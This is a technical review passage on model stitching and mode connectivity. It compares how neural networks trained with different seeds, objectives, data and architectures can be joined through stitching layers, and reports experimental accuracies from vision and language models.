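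Mode connectivity has a firmer theoretical basis. In *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020) proved that it holds for wide networks trained with SGD. For two-layer networks with *N* neurons, a path of seven straight segments joins two solutions with high probability. The loss along the path exceeds that of the worse endpoint by a term that shrinks like √(log *N*/*N*), plus another that vanishes as the training steps get smaller. The two networks may differ in their starting weights, training samples and length of training. For deeper networks with *d* input dimensions, the main term is √((*d* + log *N*)/*N*). The proof assumes that training uses each example only once and minimises squared error. For deeper networks, it also assumes that the first and last layers keep their random starting weights.

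The proof relies on a kind of redundancy called dropout stability. In these wide networks, one can switch off half the neurons and scale up the rest with little increase in loss. Roughly, the path switches off half of one network's neurons, copies neurons from the other network into their places, and then shifts the output to the copied neurons.

Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021), in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, found that dropout stability fails on CIFAR-10 and in networks of moderate size. They proved that a path exists under a milder condition. At each layer, a smaller network trained afresh on some set of at least half the neurons must be able to reach a low loss. With this construction, they found low-loss paths where the earlier one failed.

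Both conditions apply to each network separately. Neither proof requires the two networks to have similar representations, so a low-loss path between them is not evidence that they do.

### Straight lines after reordering

Linear mode connectivity is stricter, because the path must be straight. Write θ_A and θ_B for the weights of the two networks and *L* for the loss. The networks are linearly connected if the barrier

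$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big(L(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B)-\big[\alpha L(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big]\Big)$$

is close to zero. A difference in neuron order is enough to create a barrier. Consider a network with two hidden neurons that computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), which equals *x*. Its incoming weights are (1, −1) and its outgoing weights are (1, −1). Swapping the neurons makes both pairs (−1, 1), and the network still computes *x*. But halfway between the two versions every weight is zero, and so is the output.

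In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that sufficiently wide networks are separated by a barrier only because their neurons are in different orders, so some reordering of one network should make the barrier small. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a set of methods called Git Re-Basin, one of which chooses the reordering that brings the two networks' weights as close together as possible. *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that may explain why this helps. To a first approximation, the barrier grows with the squared distance between the weights and with the curvature of the loss.

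Ainsworth and colleagues connected independently trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with zero barrier, but only after making them 32 times wider. This gives them about a thousand times as many weights, since a convolution has weights for every pair of input and output channels. According to *BUMP* (2026), their method also required a particular kind of normalisation, a restriction that Jordan and colleagues later removed. In 2025, Theus and colleagues were the first to connect transformers linearly, using a broader class of transformations than reordering. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the reordering approach to networks that send each input through only some of their parts, and notes that in ResNets connectivity improves with width and worsens with depth.

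The networks in the stitching experiments had ordinary widths, so reordering their neurons probably doesn't fully explain their low penalties. This isn't conclusive, because there are too many orders to check them all and the search may miss a good one.

Even success in very wide networks is hard to interpret. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of such networks without reordering their neurons. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the normal width, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. It fell by 5.1 points with the reordering from Git Re-Basin's weight matching, but the gap between the two results was within the spread between runs. Random reordering also left accuracy high. The loss barrier was small too, once they rescaled the outputs to correct the averaged network's confidence.

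Their explanation is that the averaged network behaves like an ensemble. At layer ℓ, its activations are close to (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two original networks' activations. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) describes this as two computations that run almost independently inside the merged network. If so, a low barrier between very wide networks does not mean that their neurons can be reordered to match.

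Equivalent networks can also differ in more than the order of their neurons. In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) show that different weights can give the same results on all the inputs a layer actually receives. For example, a neuron with no connection to one pixel may recover that pixel's brightness from correlated pixels. They also assume that independent runs learn essentially the same features and differ mainly in the order of their neurons. The low correlations between neurons make this assumption doubtful for ordinary networks.

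### Averaged weights and averaged activations

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, examined what happens inside a network with averaged weights. Let *f*^(ℓ)(θ) be the activations at layer ℓ of the network with weights θ. Two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, at every layer and for every α between 0 and 1, some positive number *c* satisfies

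$$c\,f^{(\ell)}(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B)=\alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)f^{(\ell)}(\theta_B)$$

Zhou and colleagues found that whenever two networks were linearly connected, averaging their weights had approximately the same effect in nearly all layers as averaging their activations, apart from scale. Some of the pairs were independently trained networks after neuron reordering. Others were "spawned" by training one network briefly, copying it, and training the copies separately.

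Layerwise linear feature connectivity implies a loose form of linear mode connectivity. If both networks give the correct class the highest score, so does any weighted average of their scores. The averaged network can therefore make a mistake only where at least one of the originals does, and its error is at most the sum of theirs. For two networks with 8.6% error, the bound is about 17%, which doesn't guarantee that the error stays nearly constant.

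The reverse implication is an observation, not a theorem. Zhou and colleagues derive their property from two conditions, one of which they call commutativity:

$$(W_A-W_B)(H_A-H_B)=0$$

*W* is a layer's weight matrix, and *H* is the table of activations entering it. Ito and colleagues found that commutativity fails in their wide networks, even though those networks are linearly connected.

Zhou and colleagues also joined spawned networks without a stitching layer. The two networks had shared only the first 5 of 160 passes through the training data. The joined networks had errors between 9.0% and 13.4% when the receiver was a ResNet-20 whose own error was 8.6%. Direct joins between independently trained classifiers fail almost completely, so a short period of shared training is apparently enough to determine much of what each neuron will do. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the test on independently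 trained networks after reordering their neurons, which would have shown more directly whether order is the main difference.

In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that is less like stitching than it looks. They averaged one layer of two ResNet-18 networks and left the rest of one network unchanged. No single layer produced a barrier, even when the networks had different starting weights, but averaging all the layers produced one, mainly because of the middle layers. Since they did not align the neurons, the result probably shows that a network tolerates a disturbance to one layer, not that the two layers are similar.

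None of these works derives stitching connectivity from linear mode connectivity, or the reverse, and there is reason to doubt that either implies the other. Two networks that run side by side inside the network made by averaging their weights may be unable to use each other's activations, and a linear stitching layer can join layers that no reordering of neurons would align.

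## Networks trained with different objectives, labels and data

Two networks that differ only in their random seed share a training objective, which might be enough to explain why one can use the other's early layers. The claim that all successful networks learn similar representations also covers networks that differ much more, including some trained without labels or on different images. In the 2021 experiments, most joins between such networks also worked, at least up to the middle layers. In recent, much larger networks, early joins are harder than later ones, apparently because of how the stitching layer is trained.

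### Training with and without labels

In supervised training every image comes with a label. If *h* is the representation just before the last layer and *w*_c holds the last layer's weights for class *c*, the loss for an image of class *y* is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(w_y\cdot h)}{\sum_c \exp(w_c\cdot h)}$$

The loss falls as the representations of all cat pictures move in the direction of *w*_cat. It does not reward the network for distinguishing one cat from another.

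Self-supervised training replaces the labels with a task made from the images themselves. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each step starts with a batch of *N* images. Random cropping, colour distortion and blurring turn each image into two altered views. The network computes a representation of every view, and a small extra network, discarded after training, converts it into a shorter list *z*. For a view *i* whose partner is *j*, the loss is

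$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists and τ is a constant. The loss is low when a view resembles its partner more than it resembles any other view in the batch. With 4,096 images, the network has to pick the right view out of 8,191. In effect every image is a class of its own, so the network must separate cats that a supervised network is free to merge.

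The two objectives also differ in whether a network benefits from ignoring colour. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn nothing about objects. Strong colour distortion prevents this. When Chen and colleagues raised the distortion from one-eighth to full strength, SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

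Two other self-supervised methods are SwAV and DINO. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, which sorts images into clusters during training and teaches the network to predict the cluster of one view of an image from another view. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a network to reproduce the output of a "teacher", an average of the network's earlier versions.

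None of these networks outputs object labels. To turn one into a classifier, researchers freeze it and train a linear classifier on its final representation, using labels. Bansal and colleagues chose this procedure over the more common one of fine-tuning the whole network so that labels could affect only the last layer and all the features below it would be learned without them.

### Self-supervised senders on ImageNet

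Bansal and colleagues took three ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, and joined the early layers of each to the late layers of a supervised ResNet-50. SwAV, DINO and the supervised network were within a point of 75% accuracy, and SimCLR was at 68.8%. The paper summarises the penalties as "up to 5% error" and describes the self-supervised networks as stitching-connected to the supervised one at all layers.

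The SimCLR network was about 6 points less accurate than the others, so a stitched network that lost 5 points by using its early layers would be no less accurate than SimCLR itself. With early layers from SwAV or DINO, the same loss would make the stitched network less accurate than the network that supplied them, though the loss would be small compared with the 99.9% error rate of guessing among 1,000 classes.

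The depth of the join also matters. After the last block, the stitching layer and the receiver's linear classifier act as a single linear layer. This combined layer can represent any linear classifier, as long as no class's weights in the receiver's classifier are a linear combination of the other classes' weights. The last join is therefore a linear probe of the sender, and its penalty is roughly the difference in accuracy between the two networks. The penalty would be low for any sender whose final features separate the classes well, even if those features differed greatly from the receiver's.

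The middle joins are much better evidence. At those depths an untrained sender fails, and the receiver still has several nonlinear blocks that had been trained only with features from supervised learning. Those blocks worked nearly as well with the self-supervised features.

*On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) compares several self-supervised methods, including SimCLR, and reports that representations from different methods have about the same CKA as representations from repeated runs of one method. It also notes that Gwilliam and Shrivastava, in the same year, found low CKA between methods. If the first finding is right, the three successful senders are closer to one test of self-supervised training than to three independent tests.

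### SimCLR on CIFAR-10, in both directions

On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, Bansal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR and joined it to a supervised ResNet-18, using each network as the sender in turn. The penalty was at most 3 points, in the same range as for two supervised networks with different seeds. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers and indicated a larger difference than between two seeds. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two representations differ "only superficially", in directions that don't affect classification.

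"Superficially" is too strong. Bansal and colleagues tested stitching in both directions on classification, since the SimCLR receiver also ended in a classifier trained on labels. A feature that is useless for naming an object may be essential for SimCLR's own task of matching two views of an image. They did not test a stitched network on that task, where it might have failed.

*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) trained three ResNet-50 networks with SimCLR and three with labels on CIFAR-10, and computed CKA between all their layers. The outputs of the blocks were similar in the early and middle parts of the network and diverged rapidly in the last few layers. In those last layers, the SimCLR networks gave increasingly similar activations to two altered versions of the same image, while the supervised networks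 did not and instead moved sharply towards one pattern of activations for each class.

The accuracy of linear probes kept rising with depth in both SimCLR and supervised networks. A linear map can pick out the classes from the late layers of a SimCLR network, although the overall geometry of those layers differs from that of a supervised network. This is how a layer can have both a low stitching penalty and a low CKA.

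Grigg and colleagues also found that the sums *h* + *F*(*h*) leaving the blocks were similar across the two methods, but that beyond the first layers the activations inside the blocks were not. The networks therefore reached similar block outputs by different steps. Bansal and colleagues joined networks only between blocks, and saw no reason to expect different results from joins within a block. The finding by Grigg and colleagues is a reason to expect them, though a low CKA doesn't prove that a join there would fail.

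### Other evidence on the effect of the objective

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, used CKA to compare networks trained with many different supervised losses and found that, here too, the differences were visible only in the last few layers.

Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier study of behaviour in support of their result, *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020). It compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 supervised ones, measuring how often two classifiers fail on the same images beyond the overlap expected by chance from their error rates. A self-supervised and a supervised network agreed in their mistakes as much as two networks of the same kind did, while humans made different mistakes from both. Most of the self-supervised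 networks also tended, like the supervised ones, to classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict. For example, they tended to label a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant as "elephant".

SimCLR was a partial exception. It handled some kinds of noise much better and relied less on texture, though the share of its decisions based on texture, 58% to 61%, matched that of one supervised network, Inception-V3. Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether these differences came from the objective or from the strong image distortions used in SimCLR's training. All eight self-supervised networks used contrastive methods, which learn by telling images apart, and the researchers expected later methods to behave differently. The study also compared the networks' final answers, not their representations.

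Athanasiadis and colleagues looked for differences between networks that standard stitching can miss. They first used standard stitching to join a SimCLR sender to a supervised receiver on CIFAR-10, and the stitched model agreed closely with the receiver. For a stricter test, they started from random noise and built images that the sender represents almost exactly as it represents real photographs. They trained the stitching layer on these images, with the receiver's own response to them as the target. If the receiver responds to the images as it would to noise, the stitching layer learns a useless map. In this test, agreement fell faster with depth for the SimCLR sender than for a supervised sender trained from another seed. The two objectives therefore seem to produce networks that ignore different things, as one would expect from the results of Grigg and colleagues.

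The same group tested adversarial training, in which half the weight of the loss goes to images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Standard stitching on ordinary photographs suggested that the resulting "robust" networks were compatible with normal ones. The stricter test showed clear differences between the two kinds, and two robust networks were more alike than any other pair.

The broadest survey, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024), used CKA to compare the final representations of every pair of 64 vision networks on 23 image datasets. Some networks had learned from class labels, some without labels (self-supervised), and some by matching images to text. In a map of the networks by similarity, the image-text networks and most of the self-supervised ones formed separate clusters, but there was no obvious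 grouping by architecture or size. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate networks had low similarity.

The effects of objective and data are hard to separate in this survey. For example, only the image-text networks were trained on the largest collections, and every network trained on the larger version of ImageNet was supervised. The survey also takes one representation from near the end of each network, where other studies find that the objective has the greatest effect. It is good evidence that these late representations differ by objective, but it doesn't contradict the successful stitching at middle layers.

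### Changing the labels

Bansal and colleagues also kept the CIFAR-10 images and made the labels less informative. They trained one ResNet-18 only to separate animals from objects such as ships and trucks. They trained three others on the usual ten classes, with random labels replacing 10%, 50% or 100% of the originals. At 50%, about 55% of the labels are still correct if the replacements are spread evenly over the ten classes. Each network then served as the sender for a receiver trained on the correct labels.

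The first half of the layers was as good as in the standard network, except in the sender trained with fully random labels. A network trained only to tell animals from objects doesn't have to distinguish a cat from a dog, but its middle layers keep enough detail for a receiver to do so. In the later layers, the labels affected how well the join worked. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the first layers learn general features, such as curve detectors, that are useful for many tasks.

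Part of this success doesn't require training, because even an untrained sender does well at the first few joins. The most informative result is therefore the failure of the sender trained on fully random labels. It saw the same images as the others, so the images alone don't produce the shared features. The training objective apparently has to depend on what the images show, as it still does with half-random labels and self-supervised tasks.

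### Changing the images

The oldest result on different training data comes from Lenc and Vedaldi. Their receiver was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, with an error of 43%. One of their senders was trained on Places, a scene-recognition dataset, and another on a mixture of Places and ImageNet. Lenc and Vedaldi trained the stitching layers on ImageNet. The table gives the stitched models' error on ImageNet for a join after each of the five convolutional layers.

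| Sender's training images | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43% | 46% | 46% | 46% | 50% |
| Places and ImageNet | 43% | 46% | 47% | 49% | 52% |
| Places | 43% | 47% | 50% | 54% | 65% |

The first two layers are almost interchangeable whatever data the sender was trained on. By the fifth layer, the penalty is 22 points for the Places sender and 7 for the ImageNet sender. Adding ImageNet to the Places data removes most of the difference. Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that early layers are generic and late ones are specific to the task. ImageNet and Places differ in both their labels and their images, so the experiment can't show which of these matters more.

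### Joins between vision foundation models

Foundation models are large networks trained once on very broad data and then used for many tasks. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joined several that were trained with different objectives and different data, including different kinds of data. Its main pair is DINOv2, which learned from about 142 million images without labels, and SigLIP2, which learned mainly by matching images from the web to their texts. Both are vision transformers with 24 layers. At the image sizes used, each network has a grid of 24 × 24 patches, so a stitching layer can pass tokens one by one from one network to the other.

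Most of the tests use satellite images of 62 kinds of land use, such as ports and hospitals. Neither network has outputs for these classes, so Mai and colleagues add a linear classifier on top of each. When they train only the classifier, DINOv2 reaches 46.7% accuracy and SigLIP2 reaches 53.5%.

Their usual stitching layer is a two-layer network with a ReLU between the layers, applied to each token separately. It is more powerful than the linear stitching layers of 2021, so successful stitching doesn't show that the representations are the same up to a linear map.

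Even with this advantage, task-loss matching failed at early joins. With DINOv2 as the sender and a cut after layer 2, the stitched model reached only 25.1%, while direct matching with the same kind of stitching layer, followed by the usual linear classifier, reached 49.4%. Training on the task had therefore missed a much better map, so the measured penalty greatly overstated how incompatible the early layers are.

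Mai and colleagues attribute the failure to the distance between the labels and the stitching layer. The error signal starts from a single pooled summary of the image and passes back through 22 frozen layers before it reaches the stitching layer. Direct matching has a different weakness at early joins. It makes the activations there very close to the receiver's own, but the remaining layers can amplify the small differences, and the final features end up much further apart.

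Their remedy has two stages. The first, final feature matching, trains the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's final features:

$$\min_{s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert A_{>l}(s(B_{\le l}(x_i)))-A(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

*A* stands for the receiver without its classifier, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the training images. This stage uses no labels, and each image supplies a detailed target instead of a single class. The second stage is ordinary task-loss matching, starting from the layer the first stage produced. The table shows accuracy on the satellite images, with the depth of the join at the top.

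| Sender → receiver, and first stage | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, none | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, direct matching | 33.1 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, final features | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, none | 38.7 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, direct matching | 35.8 | 51.8 | 59.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
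| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, final features | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

At layer 2, the new first stage raises accuracy from 25.1% to 51.7%, close to the 53.5% of SigLIP2 on its own. At the deepest joins it adds only two or three points. The test set has 1,612 images, which gives each figure a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the small differences in the table mean little. The paper's other tables give 55.8% and 59.3% where this one has 59.8% and 61.1%.

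A bad starting point can't fully explain the failure at layer 2. Direct matching alone produced a stitching layer that worked fairly well there, with 49.4% accuracy, but training it on the task then lowered accuracy to 33.1%. Overfitting may have contributed, since there were only 14,260 training images.

### Why the early joins are hard here

In the 2014 and 2021 experiments, networks were easier to join at early layers. Mai and colleagues suggest that the early layers of foundation models may be specific to their training, with low-level visual features in DINOv2 and text-aligned features in SigLIP2, while the deep layers are more transferable. This would reverse the usual view that early layers are generic.

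Their own data give a reason to doubt it. When they joined DINOv2 to itself at layer 6, with the same stitching layer and both stages of training, accuracy was 41.5%, about 5 points below the intact network. Both sides of that join have identical features, so at least part of the difficulty must come from training the stitching layer. The number of frozen layers above that layer can't be the only cause of the difficulty, because the 2021 joins also worked in the much deeper ResNet-164. But the receiving networks in 2021 had already learned the task used to score the join, which may have made the stitching layer easier to train.

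The deep joins reach 72% accuracy, far above what either network achieves with a linear classifier alone. Near the end of the network, however, a trainable nonlinear layer can adapt the sender's features to satellite images almost directly, so accuracy that rises with depth does not show that deep layers are more alike. The proper comparison, which Mai and colleagues use, is with networks joined to themselves.

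A purely linear stitching layer, which is closer to the 2021 test, came within about 4 points of the nonlinear one in both directions from layer 10 onwards. At layer 2, it reached only 26.1% with DINOv2 as the sender, even after final feature matching, and 50.3% in the opposite direction. The low figure could mean that no good linear map exists at that join, or that training again failed to find it. Either way, this pair has not met the standard of a low penalty at every layer with a linear stitching layer.

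The best evidence that the two foundation models correspond comes from a stitching layer trained without data from the test task. Mai and colleagues trained it with final feature matching on 1.1 million general images, joining the networks after layer 22, and then fitted only the linear classifier to the satellite images. With DINOv2 as the sender, accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 54.7% for a stitching layer trained on satellite images. In the other direction, the figures were 50.0% and 50.8%. On a collection of moths and butterflies, the general layer did as well as the specialised one or slightly better. A map learned without labels carried over to two very different tasks, so it can't simply be a solution to one of them. But the join is near the end of the networks, so the stitched representation only has to work with the receiver's last two layers.

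## Networks with different architectures

DINOv2 and SigLIP2 are trained differently but have much the same architecture. The claim that all successful networks learn similar representations also covers networks with quite different architectures. The evidence for that part of the claim is thinner, and most of it comes from work other than the 2021 paper.

### What the 2021 paper tested

Bansal and colleagues predict that two successful networks can exchange parts even when their architectures differ, but they did not test this. They only joined networks of the same architecture, apart from a few joins between wider and narrower versions of one ResNet. In their abstract, they limit the result to "good networks of the same architecture", and in their conclusion they warn that joining different architectures can be tricky and needs a careful choice of stitching layer.

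Some later papers mistakenly credit Bansal and colleagues (2021) with stitching together networks of different architectures. Pan, Cai and Zhuang (2023) write in *Stitchable Neural Networks* that the 2021 experiments showed that vision transformers and convolutional networks can be stitched together without a significant loss. In *KLAS*, Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues (2026) also credit Bansal and colleagues with stitching across architectures. The mistake may have arisen because the main figure of the 2021 paper shows results for ResNets and a vision transformer side by side, although each network in it was stitched only to another of its own kind.

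Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, describe the scope correctly. They also note that the longer, pre-2021 journal version of Lenc and Vedaldi's paper includes joins between convolutional networks with different architectures (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50).

### Why such joins are harder

Different channel counts are the easiest problem to solve, because the stitching layer's matrix doesn't have to be square. But if the sender has 64 channels and the receiver expects 512, a linear map can produce outputs in at most 64 independent directions of the 512 at each position.

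Differences in grid size are harder to handle because a 1×1 convolution cannot change the size of the grid. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the grid in ResNet-18 shrinks from 56 × 56 positions after the first layers to 7 × 7 at the end, while a standard vision transformer with patches of 16 × 16 pixels keeps a 14 × 14 grid throughout. Lenc and Vedaldi noted in 2014 that a stitching layer might have to shrink or enlarge the activations. But a stitching layer that also resizes the activations may have many more weights, which makes it harder to tell whether the features came from the sender or from the stitching layer.

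Stitching connectivity assumes that both networks have the same number of layers, so it doesn't specify which layers to join when the depths differ. If one network has 8 blocks and the other has 16, block 4 of the first might correspond to block 4 of the second, to block 8, or to no block at all. *BioX-Bridge* (2025), which is about transfer between different kinds of biological signal, notes that most stitching work has stayed within one architecture family.

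### Every layer joined to every layer

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tried every pairing of blocks, so they didn't have to guess the right one. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, all of which reached more than 90% accuracy. Each network has four stages of one or two blocks each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, from ResNet-10 to ResNet-18. They used every network as a sender for every receiver, which makes 256 ordered pairs, and within each pair they joined every block of the sender to every block of the receiver, for roughly 10,000 joins in total.

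When the sender's grid was larger than the receiver's, the stitching layer was a convolution that merged each square of positions, such as 2 × 2 or 4 × 4, into one. When the sender's grid was smaller, the stitching layer copied each position into a square of identical positions and then applied a 1×1 convolution. Hernandez and colleagues trained these layers by task-loss matching.

They expected each layer of the sender to work well with one layer of the receiver, or at most with a few neighbouring ones. Instead, accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer lay proportionally at or after the receiver's. If the sender has *I* layers and the receiver *J*, joining the sender's layer *i* to the receiver's layer *j* worked when

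$$\frac{i}{I} \ge \frac{j}{J}$$

In a grid with the sender's layers as rows and the receiver's as columns, the successful joins fill a triangle. If both networks have eight blocks, the sender's block 6 can replace the receiver's first block, its first 6, or any number in between, but it cannot replace the first 7 or 8 nearly as well. Hernandez and colleagues found the same pattern between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34, in both directions. That comparison made it easier to see that relative depth matters, not the number of blocks.

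Untrained networks served as controls. Accuracy was low with an untrained network on either side, except at joins between the first layers when the sender was untrained and between the last layers when the receiver was.

The extra power of the resizing layers doesn't explain the triangle either. A convolution that merges 4 × 4 positions has 16 times as many weights as a 1 × 1 convolution between the same channels. Joins from early layers to late ones need such convolutions, yet these are the joins that failed. Most of the successful joins between different grid sizes used the weaker kind of resizing layer.

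### Does each layer have one counterpart?

The triangle is evidence against treating high accuracy as sameness. If block 6 of the sender were the same as each of the receiver's blocks 1 to 6, those six blocks would also be the same as one another. They aren't, because an early block can't replace a late one.

One solution is to require a good join in both directions, as Almudévar and Ortega do in their definition of functional similarity. A join from layer *i* to layer *j* works if *i*/*I* is at least *j*/*J*, and the reverse join works if *j*/*J* is at least *i*/*I*. Both work only when the two layers are at the same relative depth, so the two-way test leaves each layer with approximately one counterpart. This partly supports the older picture, though the rule is simplified, since the boundary of the triangle is not perfectly sharp.

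The rule can also be interpreted without assuming that the networks learn similar representations. The stitched model contains a fraction *i*/*I* of the sender's layers and a fraction 1 − *j*/*J* of the receiver's. A join succeeds exactly when these fractions add up to at least one whole network. Joining an early layer to a late one skips intermediate processing that a linear map cannot replace. Joining a late layer to an early one repeats some processing, which apparently does little harm.

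Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the stitching layer may receive all the information it needs. These networks may keep most of an image's fine detail through to their late layers, or they may discard it but the stitching layer only has to pass on the image's class. The second explanation, which they call the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitching layer finds activations that differ from the ones the receiver normally gets but still lead it to the right answer.

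Hernandez and colleagues tried to test the hacking hypothesis by training a second set of stitching layers with direct matching. If the ordinary stitching layers were hacking the receiver, their outputs should have been many orders of magnitude further from the receiver's activations than those of the matched layers. They were usually further away, but not by that much. In three of the paper's four sets of averages over all joins, the squared error of the ordinary layers was less than three times that of the matched ones. In the fourth, it was about a thousand times as large. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the ordinary layers were hacking the receiver.

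The matched layers were also a poor standard, which weakens the comparison. Stitched models that used them classified badly even after 30 passes through the data, while the ordinary layers had needed only four. In another test, the researchers joined later layers back to the first one, so that the stitching layer produced an image. The images lost detail as the layers got deeper but showed no other clear pattern. This is consistent with the networks gradually discarding detail, but it may only mean that a simple stitching layer couldn't recover it.

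These 16 networks use the same kind of block, shrink the grid in the same steps and differ only in how many blocks they have. The experiment is therefore better evidence about depth than about architecture in general.

### Convolutional networks joined to transformers

Pan and colleagues joined a convolutional network, ResNet-18, to a small Swin transformer on ImageNet. Swin is convenient because its grid shrinks with depth in the same steps as a ResNet's, so a 1×1 convolution is enough to connect them. They report that the hybrids performed well after 30 passes through the training data.

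But their aim was to build a network that can run at several sizes, and they trained all the weights along with the stitching layers, so the result is closer to full fine-tuning than to a stitching test and doesn't measure the penalty for stitching frozen networks. In their experiments with three sizes of one transformer, training only the stitching layers gave promising results for only some of the joins. The pretrained features did matter, because the same procedure failed to converge within 10 passes when it started from random weights. Sanyal and colleagues also report using fine-tuning to build workable hybrids of Swin transformers and ResNets.

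Such systems suggest that networks with different architectures can be made to work when joined, but they don't show that the two networks had learned similar representations before fine-tuning.

### A transformer joined to a recurrent network

The best measurements for frozen networks come from language models. Kotama and colleagues joined Pythia, a transformer, to RWKV, a recurrent network. A transformer uses all the previous words when it processes a new one, while RWKV carries forward a fixed-size summary of them. Both models have about 7 billion weights.

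The researchers chose a pair of models to avoid the usual obstacles. Both models have 32 blocks and use 4,096 numbers for each token (here a word or part of one). They divide text into tokens in the same way and were first trained on the same large collection of English text. No resizing is needed, so the test concerns how the models compute rather than the shape of their activations.

Their main stitching layer, the adapter, is a nonlinear network with 268 million weights, which one would normally consider far too powerful for a stitching test. However, they never trained it on the test questions or the receiver's answers. They trained it to reconstruct each model's activations from a shared code and to give the two models similar codes for the same token. For comparison, they also fitted a linear map (plus a constant) directly from one model's activations to the other's.

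The tests were ARC-Easy and SciQ, two sets of science questions. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Pythia alone scored 65.3% on ARC-Easy and 81.0% on SciQ, and RWKV alone scored 61.8% and 67.0%. The table gives the stitching penalty in percentage points, calculated from the reported accuracies, for joins after 5, 9, 17 and 25 of the sender's blocks. The receiver always continued from the same depth.

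| Sender → receiver | Stitching layer | Test | 5 | 9 | 17 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia → RWKV | Linear | ARC-Easy | 1.6 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Pythia → RWKV | Linear | SciQ | −2.6 | −1.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Pythia → RWKV | Adapter | ARC-Easy | −0.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Pythia → RWKV | Adapter | SciQ | −2.2 | 2.4 | −1.0 | −2.9 |
| RWKV → Pythia | Linear | ARC-Easy | 23.4 | 22.2 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
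| RWKV → Pythia | Linear | SciQ | 33.5 | 31.9 | 45.1 | 38.3 |
| RWKV → Pythia | Adapter | ARC-Easy | 5.7 | 6.3 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| RWKV → Pythia | Adapter | SciQ | 10.1 | 13.3 | 26.5 | 29.9 |

With Pythia as the sender, the penalties are strikingly small for two such different architectures, even with a linear map fitted without any questions. The join after 17 blocks is probably the most informative. When Kotama and colleagues connected Pythia's activations at that depth straight to its own output layer, accuracy was 17 to 18 points lower than with the adapter and RWKV's last 15 blocks, so those blocks were using the activations they received. After 25 blocks, the same shortcut did about as well as the join, so RWKV's remaining blocks contributed little.

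The linear map fails badly in the opposite direction, and the adapter's penalty grows with depth. The adapter itself causes part of this penalty, since joining Pythia to itself through the adapter lowered scores by 3 to 8 points on ARC-Easy and 6 to 11 on SciQ. The reason for the rest is unclear. The linear map predicted the receiver's activations about equally well in both directions, explaining 49% of their variance with RWKV as the sender and 54% with Pythia, so the fit doesn't account for such a large difference in performance. By the two-way standard of Almudévar and Ortega, the models are not functionally similar on these questions.

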